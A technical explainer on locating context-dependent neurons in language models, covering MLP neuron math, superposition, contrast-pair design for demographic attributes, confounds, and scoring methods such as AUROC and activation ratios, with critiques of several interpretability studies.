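# Finding context-dependent neurons in large language models and using them to control behaviour

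## What context-dependent neurons are and why they might control behaviour

A context neuron is a unit inside a language model whose activity depends on a property of the surrounding text, not only on the word the model is processing. The property can be the language of a passage, the kind of document it comes from, or something about the writer, such as age, religion or social class. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained neural networks, look for context neurons partly to learn which properties of a text a model registers and partly to control its behaviour. A neuron's activity is a single number that a program can overwrite while the model runs. If a model's treatment of elderly users depends on a few of these numbers, changing them should change the treatment.

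Overwriting a neuron requires access to the model's internals, so almost all the evidence comes from models with openly available weights, most of which have about 12 billion parameters or fewer.

### The transformer block

Nearly all modern language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, which is a list of numbers (a few thousand in a mid-sized model). A stack of blocks then updates these vectors. After the last block, a matrix converts the vector at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the model's probabilities for the next token.

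Each block has two parts. Attention moves information between positions: at the token "it", for example, attention can bring in material from a noun ten words earlier. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward layer) works on each position by itself. About two thirds of a model's parameters sit in the MLPs, by the estimate of Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023). Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it:

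$$r_\ell = r_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell$$

Here $r_\ell$ is the vector at one position after block $\ell$, and $r_0$ is the token's initial vector. This running sum is the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) unrolls the equation to show that the stream at any depth equals the initial vector plus everything the attention and MLP parts have added so far, so we can ask what any single part contributed.

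### The MLP as a sum over neurons

An MLP expands the incoming vector into a wider hidden layer, applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, and projects the result back to the width of the residual stream. A neuron is one coordinate of the hidden layer. Its activation is the value of that coordinate just before the projection, at one token of one input.

Llama, OLMo and Gemma use a gated version of this design, which Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe neuron by neuron. Let $x$ be the residual stream vector after normalisation. Neuron $j$ has a gate vector $g_j$, an input vector $u_j$ and an output vector $v_j$, and

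$$a_j = \mathrm{Swish}(g_j \cdot x)\,(u_j \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_j a_j v_j$$

Gemma uses a similar curve, GeLU, in place of Swish. Older models such as GPT-2 and the Pythia family have no gate, so the activation is a nonlinear function of one dot product, but the sum has the same form apart from constant terms. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) interpreted the sum in the way that most later work adopts. The neuron's input weights act as a key, which determines when it fires, and $v_j$ is the value that it then adds to the stream.

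The sum is matrix-vector multiplication written out, and it shows why researchers can both read a neuron and change it. They read it by recording $a_j$. They change it by replacing $a_j$ with another number $b$, which shifts the MLP's output by exactly $(b - a_j)\,v_j$ and leaves every other neuron in that layer unchanged. A neuron's effect depends on the length of $v_j$ as much as on its activation, so a neuron with large activations and a short output vector may matter little. The formula is exact only within this block. Later blocks apply their own nonlinear functions to the shifted stream, so the formula gives no direct way to predict what text the model will produce.

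Gating complicates ranking and editing neurons because a neuron's activation can be large and either positive or negative. For example, if $g_j \cdot x = 3$, Swish gives about 2.86. The activation is then about 5.7 when $u_j \cdot x = 2$ and about −5.7 when $u_j \cdot x = -2$, so the neuron adds a large multiple of $v_j$ in the first case and subtracts it in the second. If $g_j \cdot x = -3$, the activation is only about 0.3 in size for either value of $u_j \cdot x$. A search that looks only for high positive activations will miss neurons that mark a context with strongly negative ones.

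### Depending on a word and depending on a context

An MLP processes one position at a time, but its neurons can still depend on earlier text. By the time the residual stream at a given token reaches a middle block, attention has added information from the preceding tokens. A neuron's gate and input vectors can then align with whatever part of the stream marks the text as French. Pythia's blocks run attention and the MLP in parallel on the same input, so the MLP in the first block receives only the current token and its neurons cannot depend on context.

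Some neurons respond to a word's form, and others to the context it appears in. A word-form neuron fires on "bank", for example, whether the text is about lenders or rivers. A context neuron for French fires on nearly any word of a French passage, including "table", but not on "table" in an English one. Word-form neurons seem to be common. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tested models from 110 million to 70 billion parameters and found more overlap between the neurons active for one word in two meanings than between those active for two words with the same meaning. Gurnee and colleagues found context neurons in Pythia for French, Go code and patents.

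The two kinds are easy to confuse. A neuron that fires only on "est" and "les" will have a higher average activation on French text because those words are common in French, so it will look like a neuron that responds to French context. Telling them apart requires holding the token fixed and changing the text around it.

### Three claims in one hope

Much of the interest in context neurons concerns sensitive attributes such as gender, race or religion. Suppose a user asks for career advice and mentions in passing that she is Muslim. If a few neurons encode that attribute, whoever runs the model could hold them at their average values and get the advice the model would have given without the remark. This would require no retraining and would leave everything else intact. Gurnee and colleagues found individual neurons in Pythia that encoded a person's gender and whether the person was alive,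 and they proposed that ethicists and legal scholars study neurons for protected attributes.

The hope of controlling behaviour through a context-dependent neuron assumes that the neuron tracks the attribute, that the model uses the neuron, and that changing the neuron has only the intended effect. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

A careful comparison of texts can establish that a neuron tracks an attribute, since tracking is a correlation, but not that the network uses the neuron. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a description in words can fit a unit well even though the network does not use it. The formula for the gated neuron shows how this can happen. The gate and input vectors determine when the neuron fires, the output vector determines what it adds, and nothing forces the two to agree. Gerstner and Schütze compared these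 vectors in 12 models. They found that many neurons in the early and middle layers add roughly the same direction to the stream as the one they detect, while later layers tend more towards neurons that subtract it. Switching off a late neuron that fires on an attribute could therefore leave a stronger trace of the attribute in the stream than before, which a list of the texts on which the neuron fires would not reveal.

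Changing a single neuron's activation can sometimes change a model's answer. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and scaled one neuron in layer 23 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to between zero and twice its original activation. For most of the questions, this could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state. They measured only the probabilities of the capital, the state and the city, so the change may have had other effects. Recalling a capital is also a much narrower task than taking account of who the user is.

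Barez and colleagues stress that finding a mechanism, and even confirming its causal role, does not guarantee reliable control over behaviour, because other parts of the network can compensate for a change, and an edit that works in one model may fail in another. Controlling larger models may also require changing many more neurons. When Gurnee and colleagues fixed one French neuron at zero, prediction error on French text rose by 8% in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, which has about 12,000 neurons, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter version, which has about 524,000.

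### Why a neuron may not match a concept

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) suggests that neurons in large language models rarely stand for just one concept. Many are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things, and this makes them harder to understand and to use for controlling behaviour.

Gurnee and colleagues, for example, searched the early layers of Pythia for neurons that respond to 21 compound terms, such as "social security" and "prime factors", but not to the same words in other combinations. Many single neurons made this distinction almost perfectly. On a much larger body of text, however, the same neurons also fired on a wide variety of unrelated phrases, and one neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Adding up the activations of three such polysemantic neurons still separated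 "social security" from nearly every other word sequence, because few other sequences activated all three at once.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features, or properties of the input, than it has dimensions. Each feature gets a direction, a weighted combination of many coordinates, and the directions overlap a little. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this with a tiny network that compressed five features into two numbers and then tried to recover them. When all the features were usually present, the network gave each of the two most important ones its own axis and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart,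 so a measurement along one picks up about 31% of its neighbour. This leakage, called interference, does little harm if the features rarely occur together, because a nonlinear function can cut off small values. Spaces with many dimensions can hold far more features, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

It is unsettled how far this explains real language models, and Barez and colleagues still class superposition in them as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition, because they can occur without it. If two features lie on perpendicular directions, and both directions are at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, each neuron responds to both features. For this reason, Shi and colleagues define superposition by the feature directions rather than by the neurons.

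Measures of polysemanticity also have weaknesses. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) selected the 30% of GPT-2's neurons that activated most strongly for each of the two classes of film reviews in the IMDB dataset, and found that the two groups overlapped by more than 60%. But two random groups of that size would already share about 30% of their neurons, and a neuron that fires strongly on any English prose will be in both groups. Some of the overlap may also come from shared words, the confound that Ait Hou and Hwa identified.

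For controlling behaviour, the effects of polysemanticity matter more than its origin. If a neuron that tracks a user's religion also fires on chess notation, editing it will affect how the model handles both. If the model represents religion along a direction spread over thousands of neurons, no short list of neurons will capture it.

### Why neurons are still worth examining

Neurons nevertheless differ from other coordinates in the model. In the residual stream, the axes are close to arbitrary. Leaving normalisation aside, one could rotate the whole stream and undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, and the model would behave identically. The hidden layer of the MLP does not allow this, because the nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately. For example, ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), and rotating that by 45 degrees gives (0.71,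 0.71). Rotating first and then applying ReLU gives (1.41, 0) instead.

Elhage and colleagues call such a set of axes a privileged basis. It makes features more likely to line up with single neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will. Recent results are fairly encouraging. Arora and colleagues accounted for some behaviours of Llama 3.1 8B with small sets of neurons. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) found raw neurons about as easy to interpret as the units of sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to rewrite activations as a few active components.

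Another argument is that contexts in particular should get their own neurons. Only one two-word sequence can be present at any token, so thousands of these sequences can share neurons with little interference. A context such as French lasts for hundreds of tokens and can coincide with almost any other feature, which makes interference harder to avoid. Knowing the context also helps a model predict nearly every word, so Gurnee and colleagues reasoned that the model would gain enough from a clean signal to dedicate a whole neuron to it. This argument probably does not extend to a user's religion or class. Such attributes can persist through a conversation, but they presumably improve next-word prediction much less, and a model might well store them in shared neurons.

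The order of work follows from the three claims. An investigator first builds pairs of texts that differ, as far as possible, only in the attribute. The investigator then ranks neurons, either by how well their activations separate the two sides of each pair or by how much they contribute to the output; the two rankings can differ. The next step is to check on fresh text whether the top neurons respond to the attribute or to something that merely accompanies it. To test whether the model uses these neurons, the investigator replaces their activations and, as a control, does the same to an equal number of random neurons from the same layers. It makes sense to push the activations towards a desired behaviour, and to measure what else changes, only after these tests. Finally, the investigator compares the method with alternatives, including directions, sparse autoencoder features and a plain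 instruction in the prompt.

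## Building examples that isolate the attribute or context

The examples an investigator chooses determine which neurons a search can find. If every French text in a sample is a parliamentary speech and every English text is a film review, a neuron for formal speech will look like a neuron for French. So before recording activations, the investigator must decide how the texts will convey the attribute, which other differences between the texts to remove, and which tokens to measure at.

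### Contrast pairs and natural text

A contrast pair is two texts that differ only in the attribute. In *Fairness Pruning*, Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026) built such pairs to find neurons that respond to demographic attributes in Llama 3.2 1B and 3B and in Salamandra 2B, a model with strong Spanish training. One prompt reads "The Christian was applying for the job. The interviewer thought", and its partner replaces "Christian" with "Muslim". They combined 14 pairs of attribute words with five templates, each set in a different part of life, such as work or healthcare.

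These models process text from left to right, so a neuron's activations before the changed word are identical in both prompts, and any later difference must come from that word. Subtracting one activation from the other cancels most of the neuron's response to the rest of the sentence.

The design works only for attributes that can be changed by filling a slot in the prompt. Martra and colleagues also required both prompts to have the same number of tokens, so they could pair two religions only if their names had the same token length. They skipped some pairs for Salamandra because its tokenizer splits words differently. In Spanish, changing a doctor's gender means changing both the article and the noun ("el médico", "la médica").

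The results also depended on the language of the pairs. In the Llama models, only about a quarter to a third of the top 1% of neurons for an attribute in English were also in the top 1% in Spanish. Language may not be the only reason, because the Spanish set has 20 pairs of attribute words and the English set has 14.

Some contexts require natural text, because changing a single word can't turn an English passage into a French one or a press report into a patent. Natural text also preserves the ways people mention an attribute. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (Hu, Li and Gao, 2026) uses sentences from clinical notes, where a doctor might write that a patient is a "42 yo AA female" or needs a Spanish interpreter. But sentences about Black and White patients may also differ in diagnosis, length and the doctor's style, and a comparison of averages picks up all of these differences.

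### A gender neuron that tracks the topic

Suppose a researcher collects chatbot messages in which users state their gender, and finds a neuron that is much more active on the women's messages. Of the 100 women, 80 ask about knitting and 20 about plumbing, while for the 100 men these numbers are reversed. To separate gender from topic, the researcher writes four prompts and records the neuron's activation at the final question mark, which all four share.

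| Prompt | Activation |
|---|---|
| I'm a woman. How do I fix a dropped stitch? | 3.1 |
| I'm a man. How do I fix a dropped stitch? | 2.9 |
| I'm a woman. How do I fix a dripping tap? | 0.3 |
| I'm a man. How do I fix a dripping tap? | 0.1 |

Averaged over the two topics, the neuron's activation is 1.7 for women and 1.5 for men, a difference of 0.2. Averaged over the two genders, it is 3.0 for knitting and 0.2 for plumbing, a difference of 2.8, so the neuron tracks knitting rather than gender.

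The same four numbers explain the original finding. In the collected messages, the women's average is 0.8 × 3.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 2.54, and the men's is 0.2 × 2.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.66. Only 0.2 of the 1.88 difference comes from gender. Collecting more messages with the same mix of topics would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be just as misleading.

Averages can also hide the fact that a neuron responds to a combination of gender and topic. If a neuron activates at 3 for the woman asking about knitting and at 0 in the other three cases, gender and topic each appear to have an effect of 1.5. Changing this neuron would affect only women who ask about knitting, so it helps to look at all four values. A real study would need many questions per topic and several ways of stating gender, since four prompts cannot distinguish a neuron for knitting from one for the word "stitch".

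### Stated and inferred attributes

A direct cue states the attribute ("I'm a Black man"). An indirect cue is a detail that might suggest it, such as a name, a dialect or a country of origin. Direct cues are easier to control, but users seldom state their race when asking a medical question.

Tests of models' answers suggest that different types of cue for the same group are poor substitutes for each other. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal et al., 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2 on requests for health, salary and legal advice. An explicit label, a first name, an earlier conversation or African American Vernacular English conveyed the user's race. For each request, the researchers measured how far the cue shifted the answer from the one given without a cue, then correlated these shifts between cues.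 Black and White cues of the same type produced almost the same pattern of shifts (a correlation of about 0.98), while different types of cue for the same group produced much less similar patterns (about 0.66).

A neuron found using names may therefore respond to the names themselves rather than to the attribute they are meant to signal. Tonneau and colleagues recorded only the models' answers, so their results are a reason to test this possibility, not evidence about neurons. Hu and colleagues examined neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, and found only partial overlap between those identified from direct mentions of race and those identified from indirect mentions. The indirect mentions for White patients pointed strongly to Russia, because Russian was the most frequent language among the White patients in the data, so a "White" neuron identified from these mentions could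 easily be one that responds to Russian.

The strength of the cue matters too. When Tonneau and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 to infer users' race from cues that they were Black, it answered "Black" in 99.4% of cases with an explicit label, 14.5% with dialect, 5% to 11% with names and under 2% with an earlier conversation. Names may still be useful for finding race neurons, because a model's activations may contain information about race that its answers don't show. In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) trained a classifier on the residual stream of Magistral 24B using stated race, and it separated typically Black from typically White surnames almost perfectly. The two studies used different models and names, so they don't establish how much information about race Llama's activations contain.

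When a prompt states the attribute directly, some neurons might respond to self-disclosure in general rather than to the attribute. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) compared six ways of conveying age, gender or race to seven models. These were GPT-4o mini, whose size is not public, and six models with 8 to 72 billion parameters. Across 24 combinations of task and attribute, results differed significantly between groups in 20 when the user's message stated the attribute, in 9 when the cue was a real earlier conversation, and in 1 when it was a name in the system prompt (the operator's instructions to the model). They suggest that models may treat an explicit statement as a request for tailored advice. A prompt with an irrelevant disclosure, such as "I'm left-handed", would reveal neurons that respond to self-disclosure in general.

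### Which tokens to measure

Whether a search finds context neurons or word-form neurons can depend on which tokens it measures activations at. Suppose the sixth token of a 12-token prompt is "Muslim". One neuron has an activation of 6 at that token and 0 elsewhere. Another has an activation of 1 at each of the six tokens after it and 0 elsewhere. Both average 0.5 over the prompt, but at the last token the first neuron is at 0 and the second is at 1.

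Martra and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over the whole prompt before subtracting, so their score cannot distinguish these two neurons. Their prompts had equal token counts, so comparing activations at each position could have distinguished the neurons.

The two sides of a pair contain different words at the cue, so a difference in activation there may reflect only word identity. Recording at the last token of the prompt avoids this problem because that token is usually the same on both sides. The model also begins its reply at this point, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti recorded the residual stream there. However, a neuron may be inactive at the last token and become active only later, for example when the model starts to recommend a career.

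Averaging activations over the reply finds such neurons, but the two replies will usually differ in wording, and a neuron may respond to that wording instead. Feeding the model the same prewritten reply after both prompts avoids this, because any difference in activation then has to come from the prompts. However, the fixed reply may never reach the point where the attribute would have mattered.

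Token position can also confound comparisons between datasets. Hu and colleagues averaged activations over all tokens for a set of toxic statements about minorities but used the last input token for the clinical notes, so the two sets of activations are not directly comparable.

A single sentence is too short to show whether a neuron stays active through a conversation. An investigator can test this by stating the attribute in the first message, adding several turns on an unrelated subject that are identical in both versions of the conversation, and measuring the same token in each turn. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's classifiers could still identify users' attributes more than five turns after users disclosed them, with little loss of accuracy. This does not show that any individual neuron remained active, because attention can retrieve the cue from the first message later, and different neurons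 may carry the information in different turns.

Real conversations test persistence under more natural conditions but are harder to match. Tonneau and colleagues built sets of four conversations, one for each combination of race and gender. For one of their two sources, they could choose conversations with overlapping opening prompts, which controls the topic at least at the start. Weeber and colleagues used five conversations per group and removed explicit mentions of attributes, but did not control the conversations' topics.

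### Other confounds and what to hold out

The two sides of a pair can differ in vocabulary and style even when they share a topic. Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, looked for a neuron in Qwen3.5-4B that would make a fictional character more distant. They first compared guarded replies with replies in the style of an AI assistant. The neurons they selected this way either had little effect or made the character sound like a help desk. They then wrote eight pairs of guarded and eager replies, all in the character's own voice, and found a different neuron. However, every eager reply in these pairs contains an exclamation mark and no guarded reply does, so a neuron that responds to exclamation marks would separate them perfectly. Varying the words and matching the punctuation on both sides would prevent this.

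Length also needs care, because cues change how much text the model reads and how complex that text is. In Tonneau and colleagues' prompts, the type of cue explained 45% of the variance in reading grade level, which is based on sentence length and word complexity. Grade level predicted the answers of all three models on all three tasks. To control for length, researchers can give the prompts equal token counts. When one prompt includes an earlier conversation, the comparison prompt can instead include a neutral passage of the same length and difficulty.

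Dialect is harder to match because changing it changes the wording of the whole request. OLMo 2 never inferred that a user was Black from African American Vernacular English, yet its answers differed more with dialect than the other two models' answers did. The wording can therefore change behaviour even when the model makes no measurable inference about race. A better design is to write each request in both dialects and make three variants of each version, stating that the user is Black, stating that the user is White, or not mentioning race. If a neuron's activation changes with the dialect whichever race is stated, the neuron tracks dialect.

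Unbalanced groups distort averages, as in the knitting example, and can make classifiers look better than they are. Hu and colleagues trained a classifier on Mistral's activations. On direct mentions of race in the clinical notes, it was right 91% of the time, but its macro-F1, which weights each group equally, was only 0.70. The remedy is to use equal numbers of examples for every combination of attribute and topic, or to average within each combination before comparing groups.

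Testing neurons on held-out examples shows whether they depend on the particular words used to select them, but only if the held-out examples use different attribute words and templates. A random split of the 70 English pairs in *Fairness Pruning* would put the same words and templates on both sides. A better split would use four templates to rank the neurons and keep the fifth, along with some attribute words, for checking them.

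A harder test uses cues that were held out of training. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti trained their classifiers on statements such as "I'm a woman" and tested them on family roles, such as "as a husband". A neuron that passes this test probably responds to more than one phrase. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may not have inferred the attribute from the new cue.

Their training messages also mention other people, as in "I'm poor, my neighbor is rich", so that a classifier has to learn to distinguish the user's attribute from other people's. But if the neighbour always has the opposite attribute, the classifier can infer that the user is poor from "my neighbor is rich" alone. To prevent this, the user and the neighbour should share the attribute in half the prompts.

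### What coarse labels leave out

Comparing only men with women gives a score of zero to a neuron that is equally active for every stated gender, and to one that responds only to non-binary users. Adding prompts for non-binary users and prompts with no stated gender would reveal both. In the tests by Weeber and colleagues, non-binary users received clearly different results from men, women or both on six of eight tasks. Names are little help in writing prompts for non-binary users, because a name common to both men and women does not make its owner non-binary. Weeber and colleagues labelled such names "unisex" for this reason.

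Racial categories can be just as coarse. Hu and colleagues had enough clinical data for only three groups: White, Black and Asian. *Improving Equity in Deep Learning Medical Applications with the Gerchberg-Saxton Algorithm* reports 36 racial and ethnic groups among 13,980 patients from MIMIC-III, the hospital database that supplied the clinical notes. A neuron that responds only to Vietnamese patients would have a low average activation across everyone labelled Asian, so a search could miss it. A search can also give a neuron a label that is much too broad. One "Asian" neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, for example, promoted Chinese surnames such as Li, Huang and Wang.

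### What the published datasets can separate

The sets below differ greatly in size, but size does not remove a confound that runs through every example.

| Dataset | Construction and size | Can separate | Cannot separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martra and colleagues | 70 English and 100 Spanish contrast pairs | The swapped words from the rest of the sentence | Stated attributes from inferred ones |
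| Chawla and Dhiman | 8 handwritten pairs of replies | Guarded from eager replies in one voice | Eagerness from exclamation marks |
| C-REACT, used by Hu and colleagues | 17,281 sentences from clinical notes | Direct from indirect mentions of race | Race from language or country in indirect mentions |
| ToxiGen subset, used by Hu and colleagues | About 9,900 machine-written statements on 13 groups | One mentioned group from another | A group from the stereotypes about it |
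| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | 2,500 synthetic messages with stated attributes, 500 without | The user from other people mentioned | Identities outside three binary labels |
| Tonneau and colleagues | 14.8 million prompts with four types of cue | The type of cue from the group | The separate effects of topic and style in earlier conversations |
| Weeber and colleagues | 1,666 questions, six cues, ten user profiles | Effects of where and how a cue appears | Combined effects of two attributes, such as race and gender |

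Tonneau and colleagues come closest to the crossed design, because their prompts attach the same names and labels to health, salary and legal questions. Two of the three models they tested have open weights, so an investigator could rerun these prompts and record neuron activations instead of answers.

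## Ranking neurons by how well they track the context

The investigator runs the examples through the model and records every neuron's activation. A selector then reduces each neuron's activations to one score and keeps the highest-scoring neurons. The simplest selectors compare activations on texts with and without the attribute and ignore the neuron's effect on the model's output. They need little compute, because a single pass over the texts scores every neuron, but they often differ in which neurons they rank highest.

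### Three scores for one neuron

Suppose there are five texts with the attribute and five without, and one activation per text. The mean difference for neuron $j$ is its average activation on the first group minus its average on the second:

$$D_j = \mu_j^{+} - \mu_j^{-}$$

Ranking by the absolute value of $D_j$ also catches neurons that mark the attribute with negative activations. For attributes with more than two values, Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, add up the absolute differences between every pair of values:

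$$r_j = \sum_{z,z'} |q_j(z) - q_j(z')|$$

Here $q_j(z)$ is the average activation on words with value $z$, such as past tense. The method requires only averaging and sorting. Antverg and Belinkov compared it with two rankings from trained classifiers on grammatical attributes in nine languages. The classifier rankings were generally better for predicting the attribute from a few coordinates, but the mean difference was better at picking coordinates that the model used. They studied the 768 coordinates of word representations in two older models, M-BERT and XLM-R, so their result may not carry over to MLP neurons in current models.

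The activation ratio divides the averages instead of subtracting them:

$$R_j = \mu_j^{+} / \mu_j^{-}$$

It adjusts for large differences in activation size between neurons, so a rise from 0.1 to 0.3 counts as much as a rise from 10 to 30.

AUROC uses only the order of the activations. It is the share of all pairs, one text from each group, in which the text with the attribute has the higher activation, with ties counting half:

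$$\mathrm{AUROC}_j = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i=1}^{n_+}\sum_{m=1}^{n_-}\left(\mathbb{1}[a_i > b_m] + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{1}[a_i = b_m]\right)$$

For example, a neuron might have activations of 2.1, 1.8, 1.5, 0.9 and 0.4 on the texts with the attribute, and 1.0, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 on the others. The first three values each exceed all five values in the other group, which makes 15 pairs. The 0.9 exceeds four and the 0.4 exceeds three. The text with the attribute has the higher activation in 22 of the 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.88. A score near 0 would be just as informative as one near 1, because the neuron's activation would be reliably lower on texts with the attribute.

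In the table below, this is neuron A, and two more invented neurons show how much the choice of score matters.

| Neuron | With the attribute | Without it | Mean difference | Ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.1, 1.8, 1.5, 0.9, 0.4 | 1.0, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.92 | 3.2 | 0.88 |
| B | 30, 9, 8, 2, 1 | 12, 7, 4, 1.5, 0.5 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 0.64 |
| C | 0.5, 0.004, 0.003, 0.002, 0.001 | 0.005, 0.0035, 0.0025, 0.0015, 0.0005 | 0.10 | 39 | 0.60 |

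Each score ranks a different neuron first. B has the largest mean difference because its activations are large and one reached 30. Dividing the difference by the neuron's standard deviation would reduce B's advantage. C has the highest ratio because its average on the second group is close to zero. A comes first on AUROC, the only one of the three scores that a single extreme text can't dominate. If A's highest activation were 210 instead of 2.1, its mean difference would rise to 42.5 but its AUROC would stay at 0.88.

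AUROC ignores the size of a neuron's activations. A neuron that activates at 0.002 on every text with the attribute and 0.001 on every other text gets a perfect score, even though it adds almost nothing to the residual stream unless its output vector is very long.

In *Whispering Experts*, Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024) used AUROC to find neurons associated with toxic language in models with 1.5 to 40 billion parameters. They scored the outputs of all linear layers outside attention, before any nonlinearity, so their "neurons" include more than the MLP's hidden coordinates. Their data contained 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments, so average precision, a common alternative, would give a neuron unrelated to toxicity a score of about 0.2, the share of toxic comments. AUROC gives such a neuron 0.5 regardless of that share, which makes scores from different datasets easier to compare.

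For each comment, Suau and colleagues took the neuron's highest value at any token. This makes sense for toxicity, since a single insult can make a long comment toxic and an average would dilute it. But longer texts offer more chances for a high value. Suppose a neuron's activations are random, and every toxic text has 20 tokens while every non-toxic text has 10. A toxic text will then have a higher maximum than a non-toxic one two times out of three, so the neuron's AUROC will be 0.67 only because the toxic texts are longer.

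### How many neurons pass by chance

A search through hundreds of thousands of neurons will find some that match any small set of labels. If a neuron's activations have nothing to do with the attribute, all the ways of placing the five texts with the attribute among the ten ranks are equally likely, and there are

$$\binom{10}{5} = 252$$

of them. In one, the five texts take the top five ranks, and in another they take the bottom five. An unrelated neuron therefore separates the groups perfectly with probability 2/252, or about 0.8%. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, so about 3,640 of them would do so by chance. Neuron A's score of 0.88 is even less impressive. Seven of the 252 arrangements give at least 0.88, so about 12,700 unrelated neurons would match or beat it.

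Adding more examples quickly solves this problem. With 10 texts a side, about five unrelated neurons would separate the groups perfectly, and with 15 a side the expected number is 0.006. The calculation is slightly different for contrast pairs, because the natural test is whether the activation changes in the same direction in every pair. With eight pairs, as in Chawla and Dhiman's set, an unrelated neuron has a 2/256 chance of passing. In a model as large as Llama 3.1 8B, 3,584 neurons would pass by chance on average.

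These calculations assume that the texts are independent. Martra and colleagues' 70 English pairs reuse the same words and templates, so they provide less evidence than 70 unrelated pairs would.

A different risk with large samples is setting the threshold too low. Suau and colleagues count every neuron with an AUROC above 0.5 as an "expert" on toxicity, but about half of all unrelated neurons would meet that threshold. With 500 and 2,000 texts, chance scores have a standard deviation of only 0.014, so the best of 458,752 unrelated neurons would reach about 0.57, which would be a more defensible threshold. The low threshold does less harm in their method than it would elsewhere, because they multiply each expert's activation by 2(1 − AUROC), and a neuron at 0.52 keeps 96% of its activation. *SGM* (2025) applies similar scores to models that process both images and text, and changes only neurons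 above a chosen threshold.

Shuffling the labels gives a threshold without a formula. The investigator randomly reassigns "with" and "without" among the texts, reruns the whole search and notes the best score, then repeats this many times. A neuron worth keeping should beat nearly all of these best scores. For contrast pairs, the investigator swaps labels within pairs instead. Testing on fresh examples also helps remove chance results, since of the 3,640 neurons that passed by chance on the first ten texts, only about 14 would separate another ten in the same direction. Neither method rules out confounds such as the topic in the knitting example.

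### A stereotype ratio above 700,000

D'Souza (2026), in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, reports activation ratios as high as 707,766 in GPT-2 Small, a model with about 124 million parameters. The sentences come from StereoSet, a benchmark in which each sentence has a blank and three candidate words: one that completes a stereotype, one that contradicts it and one that is unrelated. D'Souza measured activations $a_s$, $a_a$ and $a_r$ on these three words and scored each sentence by

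$$s = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a_s}{a_a} + \frac{a_s}{a_r}\right)$$

The final score is the average of $s$ over all sentences about the same target, such as "schoolgirl". Coordinate 563 of the MLP output in layer 7 has the highest score, for the target "gentlemen". The paper's text lists this score under profession, but its table of maximum ratios lists it under gender. D'Souza used the 768 coordinates of the MLP's output after the final projection. Each coordinate mixes all 3,072 hidden neurons of the block, so it is not a neuron in the usual sense.

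A ratio this large depends more on how small the denominator is than on how the neuron responds to stereotypes. If $a_s$ is 0.7 and the other two activations are 0.001, the ratio is 700. If they are 0.000001, it is 700,000, although the difference between the activations has hardly changed. One such sentence can dominate the average. If nine other sentences have a ratio of 1, the average over all ten is still about 70,000.

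Near-zero denominators are certain to occur in a search of this size. MLP outputs can be positive or negative, so they often pass close to zero. With 12 layers of 768 coordinates each, 2,106 sentences and two denominators per sentence, the search involves almost 39 million denominators. If the outputs were normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the smallest denominator would be around 0.00000003. An ordinary numerator would then give a ratio in the tens of millions, so noise alone could produce the record score.

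The average ratio is misleading too, because it can exceed 1 even when there is no preference. A coordinate whose ratio is 2 to 1 in half the sentences and 1 to 2 in the other half has no preference, but its average ratio is 1.25. D'Souza treats an average of 1 as the sign that no neurons prefer stereotypes, and finds averages between 6.5 and 14.5 for MLP outputs. For race, profession and gender, the averages are even higher for the token embeddings, where the model has not yet processed any context. Since D'Souza measured at the candidate words themselves, large ratios may mean only that the three words differ.

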